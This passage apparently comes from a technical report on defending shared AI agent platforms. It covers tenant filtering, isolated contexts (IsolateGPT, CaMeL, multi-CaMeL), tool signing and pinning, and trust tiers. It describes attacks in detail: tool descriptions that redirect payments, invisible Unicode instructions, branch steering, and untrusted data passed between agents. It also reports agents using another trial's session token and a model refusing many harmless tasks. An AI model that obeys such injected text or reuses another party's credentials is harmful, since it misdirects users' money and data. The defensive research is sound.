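Baig and colleagues first suspected that the ability to run commands explained the difference between models. To test this, they gave Claude Opus 5 only the hotel tools in 15 trials and added command and file access in another 15. It changed the scope in none of the 30 trials. An agent needs some command or file access to edit the file, but having that access didn't lead this model to edit it. Another model might, so the operator should protect the scope directly.

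A signed token closes this route, since an agent can't create a valid signature. Another option is to fix the scope for the whole session. Snowflake's documentation page *Multi-tenancy for Cortex Agents* describes session values that the database uses to filter rows and that the agent's queries, code and tools can't change. Snowflake says the operator is still responsible for setting the right value at the start and attaching a filter to each table.

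Signing doesn't prevent an agent from using somebody else's valid token. Some agents in the experiment picked up the session file from a neighbouring trial, and the server recorded their calls under that trial's name. As a result, one Claude trial appeared to have obeyed an injection when another agent had made the call. The researchers spotted the mistake from the timestamps and excluded those records.

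The same thing could happen on a commercial platform. If Alder's agent obtained Birch's token, the signature would be valid and the call would be logged as Birch's. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) sets the goal that a credential should work only for the program that originally received it. Meeting that goal would prevent this misuse, but the server would have to verify the program's identity as well as the token. Logging both would help an investigator see which agent made the call.

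The hotel system's log also omits the filter the server applied to a query, though it records which tables the query used. If the accountant's agent read client 12's invoices while working for client 7, the log entry would look like one for any other permitted query.

### Filtering document searches

Agents also search collections of documents, and a search engine ranks text by how well it matches the question, regardless of who owns it. If Birch's and Alder's invoices are in the same collection, Alder's could rank first for a question from Birch.

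Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, tested a fix based on attribute-based access control. This method decides whether to allow access by comparing attributes of the user, the resource, the action and the circumstances, as Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, explain. Here, the system labels each document with its owner when it enters the collection. For a user u and a question q, the search may return only

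{d in D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

where D is the whole collection, θ is the minimum relevance score, and P is the access rule. A document has to pass both tests, so a high relevance score can't make up for a lack of permission.

The researchers created three artificial tenants, for finance, engineering and legal work, with 100 documents each. They asked 300 questions on behalf of one tenant about another's documents. Without the filter, 98% to 100% of the questions returned at least one piece of text that the user had no right to see, but none did with the filter on.

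The tests also included 90 prompt injections, such as requests worded as if they came from someone with a special role or someone debugging the system. Without the filter, 72 of them retrieved another tenant's data when the agent program ran on the user's side, and 56 did so when it ran on the server. With the filter, all 90 failed in both set-ups.

The injections succeeded less often than the ordinary questions, which suggests that the search caused the leaks and the attackers' wording added little. The filter worked because it removed forbidden documents before the model could read them. The test used artificial data and a mock login service, so it shows that the filter worked in this software but provides little evidence about mistakes in a real company's access rules.

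The filter also has to run where users can't bypass it. When the agent program ran on the user's side, the filter worked only because the program called the filtered search, and a malicious program could have called the unfiltered one. Running the agent program on the server prevents this, but it added about three seconds to each answer in this test. The filtering itself added only about 19 milliseconds to each search.

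AWS acknowledges a similar weakness in its own document search. The agent's code adds the tenant filter to each request, and AWS's permission system can't check that the filter is there. For stricter isolation, AWS suggests a separate document collection for each group.

Some databases find the closest matches across all tenants and then discard the forbidden ones. This can lose relevant results, because other tenants' text fills the list before the filter runs. Arceo and Narsing found that this method returned all the relevant results from a collection of 100 pieces of text, but only 10% of them from 1,000 pieces and 0.2% from 50,000. Databases that filter during the search avoid the problem.

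A correct filter can still let Alder's text through. Once Birch files an invoice from Alder, the document carries Birch's label, so Birch's agent may read it along with any instructions in it.

### Payments that Birch's agent is allowed to make

The protections described so far limit whose data an agent can read. They don't stop Alder's tool from misusing permissions that Birch's agent legitimately has, such as permission to send payments.

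If Alder's description gets the agent to put Alder's account number in a payment call, the call passes every check described so far. The payment tool has no tenant argument, the token is genuine, and the bookkeeper's role allows payments. Surapani and colleagues argue that the system should check whether the right person authorised this particular action, because a valid credential doesn't prove that.

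Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of common agent software, including LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All of these let a developer limit which tools an agent has, but none automatically checks whether the operator has approved the values in a call, such as the account or the amount.

In a test with simulated payments, LangChain carried out a call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. Mellafe Zuvic then added a check against a list of approved accounts, kept where the model couldn't change it, and the check blocked the same call. It also blocked all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that was given 40 attempts and the reason for each refusal.

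Birch could use such a list for its regular suppliers, with a person approving each new account. This would stop the payment to Alder's account unless Alder was already an approved supplier. It wouldn't catch a false exchange rate, because the account would be correct and the amount could still be under Birch's limit.

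## Separating contexts by tenant and by tool

A list of approved accounts can stop a payment to a stranger, but Alder's text can still affect everything else Birch's agent does. A second defence keeps such text away from the model that makes decisions. The operator can separate tenants from each other, tools from each other, or reading a document from the actions that follow.

Training can't replace this separation, because a model receives instructions and data through one channel. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, conclude that some wording will always have a chance of passing as a genuine instruction, though their proof is a sketch that doesn't quantify the chance. When the operator's code copies a passage into a context, it can identify the source without relying on the wording, so an attacker can't disguise the source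 by changing the text.

### A separate context for each tenant

A per-tenant context contains only text that belongs to one tenant or that this tenant has admitted. To build one for Birch, the operator has to separate six things:

| Part | What Birch should have | What a shared version could let in |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Only the tools that Birch's administrator enabled | Descriptions of tools that Birch never chose |
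| Conversation history | Its own record, started afresh for each job where possible | Another tenant's messages |
| Memory | A store that only Birch's agents write to and search | Another tenant's notes and logins |
| Document search | Its own collection, or a filter that runs before the model reads anything | Another tenant's documents |
| Caches | Entries that the software reuses only for Birch | Another tenant's tool list, or clues to its prompts |
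| Execution containers | A clean container that shares no writable service with other tenants | Leftover files, or commands stored for later |

The memory row covers anything an agent has learned as well as saved conversations. Bhattarai and Vu describe a research group whose agent records one scientist's preferred methods in a shared "playbook". When a colleague asks what the group is working on, the agent's summary reveals unpublished research. Splitting the store by user was the only measure So and colleagues found to reduce exposure to zero, so searching the store carefully is not enough.

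With all six parts separate, Alder can't get text into Birch's model's context until Birch enables the converter or accepts a document from Alder. This protects the many tenants who have no interest in Alder's tool.

Birch's administrator then enables the converter, so the operator copies Alder's description into Birch's context. The description can redirect the payment without crossing any boundary between tenants. To prevent that, the operator needs another boundary inside Birch's own work, between the converter and the payment tool.

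### Attack success with more servers

Maloyan and Namiot measured how much an attacker gains from sharing a context with other tools. They ran 847 attack scenarios on MCP servers for files, code repositories, databases and Slack messages, plus a fifth, malicious server they built. They adapted 710 scenarios from two collections, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and wrote 137 to target MCP itself. The three models they tested all date from 2024, so the differences between set-ups are more informative than the attack success rates themselves.

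In one test, the attacker controlled a single server while the researchers varied the total number:

| Servers connected | Attack success rate | Rate at which the attack spread to other servers |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 47.8% | Not applicable |
| 2 | 58.4% | 34.2% |
| 3 | 67.1% | 51.8% |
| 5 | 78.3% | 72.4% |

Each extra server gives the attacker more to exploit. An operator can limit this without a redesign by loading only the tools a job needs. For example, Birch's agent might have 20 tools but need only three to pay the Lyon invoice.

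Maloyan and Namiot also gave the agents equivalent tools as direct function calls, without MCP. Attacks succeeded in 26.4% of attempts, compared with 52.8% through MCP. The abstract gives the increase as 23–41%, but the increases for individual attack types range from 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points. Maloyan and Namiot attribute the difference to the protocol's lack of isolation. This explanation is incomplete, because an agent that calls functions directly usually collects all the results in one context too.

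Their most useful result for an operator is the price of separation. They compared three rules for moving data between servers:

| Rule | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| No restriction | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| User approves each flow | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| No flow between servers | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Asking the user lowered attack success by 29.6 points and task completion by 6.8 points. Moving from there to strict separation lowered attack success by another 23 points, but it also lowered task completion by another 25.6 points. Birch's payment would fail under strict separation because the invoice total couldn't reach the converter. On another platform, the drop in task completion would depend on how many jobs need data from more than one server.

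The 31.7% in the middle row depends on users reading each request carefully. Maloyan and Namiot warn that people who see too many requests may start approving them out of habit, which would raise that figure.

In the same paper, Maloyan and Namiot propose AttestMCP, an extension to the protocol. Each server would need a signed certificate listing what it may do, and every message would carry a code proving which server sent it. Data could move between servers only if the user authorised it. The extension adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message, and they report that it reduces overall attack success from 52.8% to 12.4%.

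Maloyan and Namiot report that attacks crossing between servers succeed against AttestMCP 8.7% of the time, but that figure is for strict separation. By default, AttestMCP asks the user, and the paper's table gives a rate of 31.7% for that setting. An operator who wants strict separation should therefore expect to complete 61.8% of tasks, not 87.4%. Maloyan and Namiot didn't test attacks designed to get round AttestMCP, and a valid certificate for Alder's server wouldn't make Alder's description harmless.

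### A separate context for each tool

A less drastic approach lets tools exchange data but restricts what they can send. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) gives each tool, or "app", its own model, memory and context, in a unit called a spoke. Spokes can't communicate directly. A central hub receives the user's request, chooses the apps and passes messages between them. Ordinary code handles the messages, so no wording in a message can change how the hub delivers it.

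Birch's payment would go like this:

1. The bookkeeper asks the agent to pay the invoice. A planning model in the hub chooses the payment app, with the invoice reader and the converter as helpers.
2. The hub starts the payment spoke and, with the bookkeeper's permission, gives it the request and any data it needs.
3. The payment spoke asks the hub for the invoice details. The hub specifies the format of the request and the answer, such as an amount, a currency and an account number, and relays both with the bookkeeper's consent.
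4. The payment spoke asks for a conversion in the same way. The hub sends the amount and two currencies to the converter's spoke, where a separate model reads Alder's description.
5. The converter's spoke returns a number. Code checks the format before the payment spoke's model reads it.
6. The bookkeeper approves the payment, and the payment app sends it.

Alder's passage about settling foreign invoices stays in a spoke that has no payment tool. Wu and colleagues tested similar tool shadowing with two ride-hailing apps. One app's text included an instruction for the model to add $10 to the other's fares. The attack worked when the apps shared a context but failed when each had its own.

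They then ran 1,598 attacks, most of them from InjecAgent, using GPT-4. Attacks succeeded 20.2% of the time on a comparison system where all the apps shared a context. On IsolateGPT, an attack could continue only if the user gave permission. The permission dialog appeared in 7.6% of cases, always with a warning, so the success rate would have been at most 7.6% for a user who approved everything and zero for one who obeyed every warning. For attacks that tried to steal financial data from another app, the dialog appeared in 19.1% of cases. The researchers did not measure how well users would decide whether to give permission.

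Isolation didn't reduce the quality of the results. Both systems gave correct final answers to all the queries that used one app or several independent apps, and to 95% of those where apps had to work together. IsolateGPT was slower, though, especially with several apps:

| Type of query | Queries | Average time, shared context | Average time, IsolateGPT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No apps | 42 | 19.5 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
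| One app | 20 | 32.0 seconds | 39.2 seconds |
| Several independent apps | 20 | 30.3 seconds | 65.3 seconds |
| Several apps working together | 21 | 24.7 seconds | 49.3 seconds |

Wu and colleagues report an overhead below 30% for about three-quarters of the queries, but 42 of the 103 queries used no apps. Birch's payment resembles the queries in the last row, which took twice as long. IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run on a sample of the queries.

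The design has a gap at the first step, where the hub's planning model reads the apps' descriptions to choose which ones to use. Alder's text therefore still reaches a model that affects the whole job. That text could also affect the warnings, because the hub issues them when a spoke's request doesn't match the hub's plan. Wu and colleagues assume that somebody has vetted the descriptions. An operator could avoid relying on that assumption by writing its own short description of each app.

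The design does not address attacks within a single app. For example, an invoice might contain text that makes the invoice reader's model return the attacker's account number. The number would be in the right format, so the hub would pass it on.

IsolateGPT also can't pay invoices overnight while nobody is at work, because it requires explicit consent before any irreversible action, even if a user has given two apps standing permission to exchange data. Birch may welcome that requirement for large payments but find it tiresome for a hundred small ones.

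WashU Engineering's *Traditional computer security principles can help develop secure agentic systems* reports that the researchers worked with LlamaIndex, which makes software for building agents, to offer the IsolateGPT design to developers as a ready-made package.

### A quarantined model for untrusted text

An operator can also separate text by how much it trusts the source, regardless of which tool the text came from. Willison proposed one such design, the Dual LLM pattern, in 2023. It uses a privileged model that can call tools and reads only trusted instructions, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text and has no tools. The surrounding program stores the quarantined model's answers under names, and the privileged model uses those names without seeing the answers.

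When Birch's bookkeeper asks for the payment, the privileged model calls the invoice reader. The program stores the result and gives the privileged model only its name, "invoice". The privileged model then has the quarantined model extract the amount, currency and account number. Finally, it instructs the program to send the stored amount to the converter and pay the converted sum to the stored account. If the invoice's footer contains an instruction to forward Birch's files, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot forward anything.

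The quarantined model could still return the wrong account number. The calls would be the ones the bookkeeper wanted, but the money would go to the attacker, because separating the models protects the choice of actions but not the values used in them.

The pattern also can't handle a request such as "do what the supplier's letter asks to correct our account", because the model that chooses actions isn't allowed to read the letter.

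*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) tested the pattern on agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The privileged model can't see the screen, so it must write a complete plan in advance, with a branch for each expected situation. During the task, a quarantined model looks at the screen and answers questions written into the plan, such as whether a cookie notice is visible. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, this design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

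The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for tasks where the agent used ordinary tools. Birch's payment is closer to the ordinary-tool tasks, so 57% is probably too pessimistic for it.

More branches also give an attacker more to choose from. In an attack they call branch steering, Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent followed its plan for dismissing cookie notices, clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. Birch would face the same problem if its agent's plan were to use a new account number whenever one appeared in an invoice. An attacker could then exploit the plan by putting a new account number in an invoice, without injecting an instruction.

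### CaMeL and the payment plan

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) combines a quarantined model with a plan written before the agent reads any untrusted results. It also adds rules about data to address the problem of the false account number. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that the privileged model writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

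For Birch, the program might look like this:

```
invoice = read_invoice("Lyon supplier")
details = quarantined_model("amount, currency, account", invoice)
pounds = convert(details.amount, details.currency, "GBP")
pay(details.account, pounds)
```

Text in the invoice can change the values but can't add a fifth line. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. The account number's label lists the invoice as its source. The sum in pounds depends on both the invoice and Alder's server. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the operator's rules to these labels and allows or blocks the call.

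If the label for permitted readers allows only Birch and its bank to read an account number, the interpreter can stop an agent from sending that number to the converter as the "amount".

The rules for payments are harder to write. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example that, in simplified notation, requires the following at every point in the plan:

pay is called ⇒ neither the recipient nor the amount is tainted

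A value is tainted if it comes from an untrusted source or depends on one. This rule would block every invoice payment in the program above, because the account number and the amount both come from the invoice.

Birch could solve half of this problem by keeping suppliers' account numbers in its own records. The bookkeeper would name the supplier, and a trusted tool would look up the account number without using the invoice. The amount would still be tainted, so the operator would have to allow tainted amounts that pass other checks, such as a payment limit and a comparison with a second exchange rate.

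A rule can also fail to check the value that matters. In a worked example from Garby and colleagues, an agent takes an email's recipient from an untrusted message. The rule checks only the subject and body, so the email passes even though its recipient is labeled untrusted. That is reasonable if the user wanted to reply to an address in the message, but leaving an account number unchecked in the same way would be dangerous.

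CaMeL applies its rules during the job, when the agent may already have done most of the work. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks some of them before the first tool call. It converts the program into a map of every path the plan could take, and a standard verification tool looks for a path that breaks a rule. If the tool finds one, the planning model receives a description of it and tries to repair the plan. The check assumes that a loop could repeat any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans. Rules about particular values, such as Birch's payment limit, still have to be checked while the job runs.

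The labels can also be wrong. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss the influence of data that determines whether a step runs. For example, a plan might start with Birch's usual account for a supplier and replace it only if the invoice mentions a second branch. If the invoice doesn't mention one, the interpreter skips the replacement, and the account keeps its trusted label even though the invoice affected the outcome.

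Some ordinary work doesn't fit a fixed plan. An invoice might include a note that it replaces an earlier one that Birch has already partly paid. A human bookkeeper would look up the earlier payment and send the difference. CaMeL can do this only if the privileged model included this case in its plan before anyone opened the invoice.

### CaMeL with several agents

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, showed this with three agents, each running CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction, planted by the researchers, to email the data to an outside address. The first agent fetched the data, and a coordinating agent put a summary into its written request to a third agent. The third agent's planning model read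 the whole request as its user's instructions and included emailing the outside address in its plan.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it crosses from one agent to another. They argue that any hierarchy of two or more agents is vulnerable if one of them uses an untrusted tool, because there will always be some request that leads an agent to include the tool's result in its instructions to another agent. The argument establishes that the failure is possible, but not how common it is.

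Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request one agent sends another into an instruction and a set of named values that the receiving agent's planning model can't see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Birch's coordinating agent could write "pay the account provided" and put the account number in a named value, but it couldn't paste the invoice into the instruction.

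To measure the effect, they adapted AgentDojo for systems with several agents. The new benchmark has 97 harmless tasks, some of them in banking, and each model also faced 949 tasks with an attack. The researchers set no rules about data, so the results reflect only the fixed plans and the separation between models:

| Model | Attack success: no CaMeL | Attack success: CaMeL | Attack success: multi-CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed: no CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed: CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed: multi-CaMeL |
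|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Running CaMeL in each agent stopped nearly all the attacks, and those that still succeeded all used boundary laundering. Claude Fable 5's scores need careful interpretation because it refused 52 of the 97 attack-free tasks. It completed 67 of the 97 without CaMeL, so it must have refused some of those 52 only in other set-ups. The researchers suspect that it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the other 45 tasks, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

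For GPT-5.5, multi-CaMeL reduced task completion by 20.6 points and prevented no attacks, because none had succeeded without it. This table alone gives an operator no reason to use it, so the case for it depends on attacks that the benchmark doesn't include. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt have succeeded against every leading model in large tests, whereas a fixed plan stays the same however an attacker words an instruction in a tool's result.

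Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent learned something during the job that called for an action outside its plan. In others, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, so it returned data for similar ones. The plan then continued with the wrong data. Alder's converter could cause a similar error by returning last week's exchange rate when today's was unavailable.

### Alder's description and the planning model

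CaMeL keeps tools' results away from the planning model, but that model still has to know which tools exist. Peters-Gill and colleagues treat tool descriptions as trusted. Alder wrote one of those descriptions, so its passage about settling foreign invoices would reach the planning model before the model wrote the program. The passage could lead the model to add a step, which the interpreter would run like any other.

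Planning in advance increases the need for tool descriptions. An ordinary agent can work out a tool's output format from its result, but CaMeL's planning model never sees the result. For their tests, Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add full details of every tool's output to the descriptions. On a shared platform, the operator would have to either write these details or accept more text from publishers.

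*SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that keep data between requests, describes a system called ACE that avoids the problem. ACE first defines abstract tools from the user's request alone. For Birch, one of them might take an amount and two currencies and return a number. ACE writes a plan with these abstract tools and only then matches each one to an installed tool. It checks the plan before running it.

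Alder's description could still help the converter get chosen at the matching stage, so tool squatting would remain a danger. But because the description would arrive after the plan was made, it couldn't add a payment to the plan. This comes much closer to Birch's goal of limiting Alder's influence to the calls and fields Birch has granted.

### How much do tools need to share?

People use agents partly because agents can combine tools in ways that nobody planned, and each of these designs limits such combinations. Agents completed about a third fewer tasks under Maloyan and Namiot's strict rule. If every platform had a similar drop, many customers would reasonably accept the risk of prompt injection instead.

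Exchanging structured data between tools recovers part of the loss, because many jobs need to pass only a few values. IsolateGPT matched the shared system's 95% score on jobs that required apps to work together, but there were only 21 such jobs and the tests were fairly easy. GPT-5.5 completed 87.5% of 112 industrial maintenance tasks without CaMeL and 79.5% with multi-CaMeL.

Peters-Gill and colleagues expect multi-CaMeL to reduce performance less as models improve. Their results partly support this. On the maintenance tasks, GPT-4.1 lost 33.0 points with multi-CaMeL, while GPT-5.5 lost only 8.0. But Claude Fable 5 lost 20.5 points on the same tasks, so an operator can't assume that a stronger model will solve the problem.

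Birch's payment suits structured exchange well. The converter takes an amount and two currencies and returns a number, so ordinary code could call Alder's server whenever an invoice isn't in pounds. No model would have to read Alder's description, and Alder could influence the payment only through the exchange rate.

A letter about a disputed bill needs different handling because nobody knows in advance what the supplier will ask for. The operator could let an agent without access to the payment tool read the letter in an ordinary shared context and draft a recommendation. The bookkeeper would then decide whether to pay, and would need to keep in mind that the letter could have influenced the draft.

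## Trust tiers and control over tool registration

Separate contexts work best for tools that exchange a few values. With other tools, Birch's model has to read text that a stranger wrote, so the operator must decide at registration which strangers may supply that text. The operator must also decide what the text may affect, and can do this with trust tiers, which are classes that limit what a tool or publisher may do and what its text may influence.

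### Who may publish, and under what name

Narajala, Huang and Habler (2025), in *Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting*, propose a registry where only an administrator can add a tool or an agent, after a security review or approval by two people. Agents have to log in before searching the registry, and they see only the tools that its policies let them use. Before an agent calls a tool, the registry checks the policy again and issues a short-lived credential for that tool.

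This prevents a stranger from listing a fake payment tool, but an administrator could still list one. One of the paper's two worked examples is a rogue administrator who registers a code scanner that plants backdoors. Yet the design assumes a trusted administrator, which the paper lists as a limitation. Requiring two people to approve every tool would reduce the risk from a rogue administrator.

The registry also gives each tool a trust score based on how current its version is, whether its dependencies have known vulnerabilities, and how well the vendor has fixed past problems. An agent can refuse tools below a minimum score. The score mainly measures maintenance, so if Alder kept its software up to date but published a description that redirects payments, its score would stay high until somebody reported the attack. Narajala and colleagues leave the score's formula and testing against real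 attacks to future work.

That design is for a single company. An operator with thousands of outside publishers can't know them all, so it may only be able to check their identities, for example that Alder is a real company and controls the web domain it claims. This stops an attacker from posing as Birch's bank and makes it harder for a banned publisher to return, but it doesn't stop an attacker who sets up a genuine company or breaks into Alder's account.

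Reserved names stop Alder from registering a tool under the name of the operator's payment tool, but they don't prevent tool squatting under a similar name.

### What a reviewer sees

Reading the description is the only one of these checks that could catch Alder's passage about settling foreign invoices. It works only if the reviewer reads the same text that the model receives.

In *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, Rashidi (2026) tested that assumption with a real MCP client and a malicious server. The server used eight techniques to present an attacker's text or tool to a model, involving descriptions, input schemas, tool names, error messages, and a definition that changed after approval. For each technique, a program recorded whether the text reached the point where a host would give it to a model, whether a keyword filter caught it,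 and whether it was missing from a simulated approval screen.

All eight techniques delivered their text, and four got past the filter. One of those four was also invisible on the screen because it used a block of Unicode characters originally meant for language tags. Common terminals, chat windows and code editors display nothing for these characters, but the software that prepares a model's input still passes them on. The reviewer would have seen only a three-word description of a code formatter, while the model's input also contained a hidden instruction.

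The filter flagged a text only if it contained both a commanding phrase and a sensitive term, such as "password". Two techniques avoided it by making the attack look like configuration. One asked for confidential text in a parameter's description, and the other set a default value that turned off safety restrictions. A third used only the name of a trusted tool and contained no instruction for the filter to find, so Rashidi also recommends identifying tools by their origin. A person could have spotted all three if the approval screen showed the whole definition.

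The experiment had no human reviewers and didn't test any commercial product. Its approval screen was a program that removed invisible characters, so the hidden text could not appear on it. Rashidi knows of no mainstream client that handles these characters safely, but each product would need its own test. The study didn't measure whether models obey the hidden text. The results were the same with three server libraries, though two come from the same official software kit.

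An approval screen should visibly mark any character it can't display, or reject the definition. An operator with a central catalogue can reject such characters at registration, since a currency converter doesn't need them. These checks don't cover harmful instructions written in visible text, which a reviewer may still approve, or the results that Alder's server returns later, which no reviewer sees.

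### Signed and pinned definitions

A review covers a tool's text only as it stood on the day of the review. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose an extension to MCP that would detect later changes:

1. The publisher signs the whole definition with a private key, including the description, the input and output formats, the version number and the permissions the tool needs.
2. The client checks the signature with the publisher's public key before a user or model sees the definition.
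3. The user approves the tool. The client stores the version number and a hash, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the text.
4. When the client next receives the definition, it compares the two. A new version needs fresh approval, and so does altered text under the same version number.

Bhatt and colleagues say that this prevents "tool poisoning", by which they mean a tool impersonating a trusted company's. A signature stops that unless the attacker steals the company's private key, but it doesn't stop Alder from signing a harmful description of its own. Rashidi points out that a signed definition can also contain invisible text.

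Pinning, which compares a tool's current definition with the approved text, catches changes made after approval. An operator can do it without any keys.

MCP leaves control over tool registration to the host. A server can notify the client that its tool list has changed, but the notification only prompts the client to fetch the new list, and a server can change a definition without sending one. In Rashidi's test, a file-listing tool kept its name while its description gained a malicious passage between two requests. The protocol did not require anyone to approve the new text.

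The hash has to cover everything the model reads, including parameter descriptions and default values, but it can't cover the code on Alder's server. ETDI partly addresses this by adding a hash of the tool's API contract, the formal statement of what requests it accepts and what it returns. The client would then detect the change if the converter started requesting account numbers, but not if it took the same inputs and returned a false exchange rate. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, someone changes a wallpaper tool's server-side code so that it also searches the user's documents. ETDI could miss that too if the contract stayed the same.

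The operator also needs a rule for old versions. The paper's sample code logs a warning when a version is older than the approved one, and a comment leaves the decision to policy. Blocking the old version is safer, since an old definition can have a valid signature and still contain a fault that the publisher has since fixed.

Renewed approval can become a burden. If Birch uses 20 tools and each changes once a month, its administrator will receive 240 requests a year, many of them about trivial edits. On a shared platform, the operator can review each change once for all tenants and keep supplying the last approved text until the review is done. It can then ask tenants for approval only when a tool requests new data or permissions. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge this burden but didn't measure it. They built a prototype and argue that it is secure, but they give no test results to support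 this.

### Withdrawing a tool

If Alder's converter turns out to be malicious, the operator needs to withdraw it from every tenant at once. In the registry that Narajala and colleagues propose, deactivating a tool also cancels the credentials for using it, which stops further calls.

A tool description can do harm without a call, so the operator has to do more than cancel credentials. It also has to delete Alder's text from cached tool lists and end any jobs that have it in their contexts. Agents may have saved notes based on the text, so somebody has to search those too. Revocation doesn't undo payments Birch has already made, and it depends on somebody noticing the attack.

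### Which party can apply each control

No single check covers a tool's whole life, so it matters who can carry out each one. *MCP-DPT* sorts 49 attacks by which part of an MCP system could stop them first and which part serves as a fallback. Both are needed, for example, when a tool turns malicious after approval. The registry can check only the text and declared interface at submission, but the host can monitor what the tool does when it runs.

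The paper divides an MCP system into six layers. Applied to Birch's case, they look like this:

| Layer | Who runs it | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Platform operator | Checking identity, reserving names, reviewing text, withdrawing tools |
| Host | Platform operator | Comparing definitions, restricting actions |
| Client | Platform operator | Verifying signatures and data formats |
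| Network connection | Operator and Alder | Encrypting messages, confirming which server is answering |
| Tool server | Alder | Checking inputs, protecting signing keys |
| Model | Model developer | Training against prompt injection |

*MCP-DPT* stresses that no single party controls every layer. A shared platform has an advantage over most MCP systems because its operator controls three of the layers. Birch controls none, but it can choose its tools and set payment limits. Before enabling a tool, it can also ask whether the operator reviews every change to a tool's description and how quickly a withdrawn tool disappears from running jobs.

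The paper also judges which attacks 13 existing defences could address in principle, without testing them. It concludes that the defences mostly inspect and monitor tools, and do less to protect hosts and network connections. That may be right, but the percentages are a poor guide to particular products. In the summary table, ToolHive, which manages the deployment of MCP servers, is listed as covering every registry attack, but in the attack-by-attack table it is listed as covering none.

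### Four tiers of text

The operator can now class the text in a context by who wrote it:

| Tier | Source | In Birch's contexts |
|---:|---|---|
| 4 | Operator's own | General instructions, the payment tool's definition |
| 3 | Tenant's own | Birch's instructions and records, the bookkeeper's requests, Birch's private tools |
| 2 | Verified publisher | Text from a publisher whose identity the operator has checked and whose definition it has reviewed and pinned |
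| 1 | Open registration | Text from any other publisher |

A tool's tier depends on whose agent is using it. Alder's converter is in tier 3 for Alder's own agent, but it can't be above tier 2 for Birch's.

A text's trust tier also depends on its author, who may not be the tool's provider. The operator owns the invoice reader, but the invoice comes from the supplier in Lyon. Anyone can send an invoice, so the operator should put the invoice's text in tier 1.

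Tiers can directly limit what a tool can do. For example, the operator could let tier 1 tools receive only the fields that a tenant has approved, and omit these tools from searches by tenants who haven't enabled them.

Limits on calls are not enough to protect the payment, though, because Alder's description could redirect it without a call to the converter. Bhatt and colleagues suggest recording the chain of tools that led to each call, so that a policy could forbid the converter from leading to a payment. In this case the converter would not appear in the chain, so the operator has to keep track of what the model has read.

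### The low-water-mark rule

Kenneth Biba's integrity model, a set of rules from the 1970s for protecting data from less trustworthy sources, is one way to do this. Under its low-water-mark rule, a program's trust level drops to that of the least trusted data it has read, and the program can no longer change anything above that level.

For an agent, let C be all the text in the context, and let tier(t) be the tier of a piece of text t. The context's level is

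level(C) = the lowest tier(t) for any t in C

Each action a has a minimum level, need(a), and the host allows the action only if

level(C) ≥ need(a)

Suppose that a payment needs level 3. The bookkeeper asks the agent to pay £1,032 to the Lyon supplier, whose account number is in Birch's own records. Whether the payment can go ahead depends on what else the model has read:

| Context | Level | Payment |
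|---|---:|---|
| Text from the operator and Birch only | 3 | Allowed |
| That text plus Alder's definition, in tier 1 | 1 | Blocked |
| That text plus Alder's definition, in tier 2 | 2 | Blocked |
| That text plus the supplier's invoice, without the converter | 1 | Blocked |

If Alder's description has led the model to enter a different account number, the rule stops the payment without anyone having to recognise the attack. It also stops the payment if Alder is honest and the model has ignored the description. The payment is in pounds, so the agent doesn't need the converter, but the rule blocks every payment while the converter's definition is in the context.

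The last row is worse for an accountancy, because the agent can't pay an invoice once it has read one.

The operator can reduce the damage by loading Alder's definition only when a job involves a foreign currency, which leaves other jobs at level 3. It can also let the bookkeeper approve a blocked payment after checking the account and the amount, though then the agent can't pay bills overnight. Separate contexts can restore some of the lost actions.

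Lowering the minimum for payments to level 2 would be a bad solution. It would help only if the operator had verified Alder, and text from any verified publisher could then redirect Birch's money.

### How FIDES tracks trust

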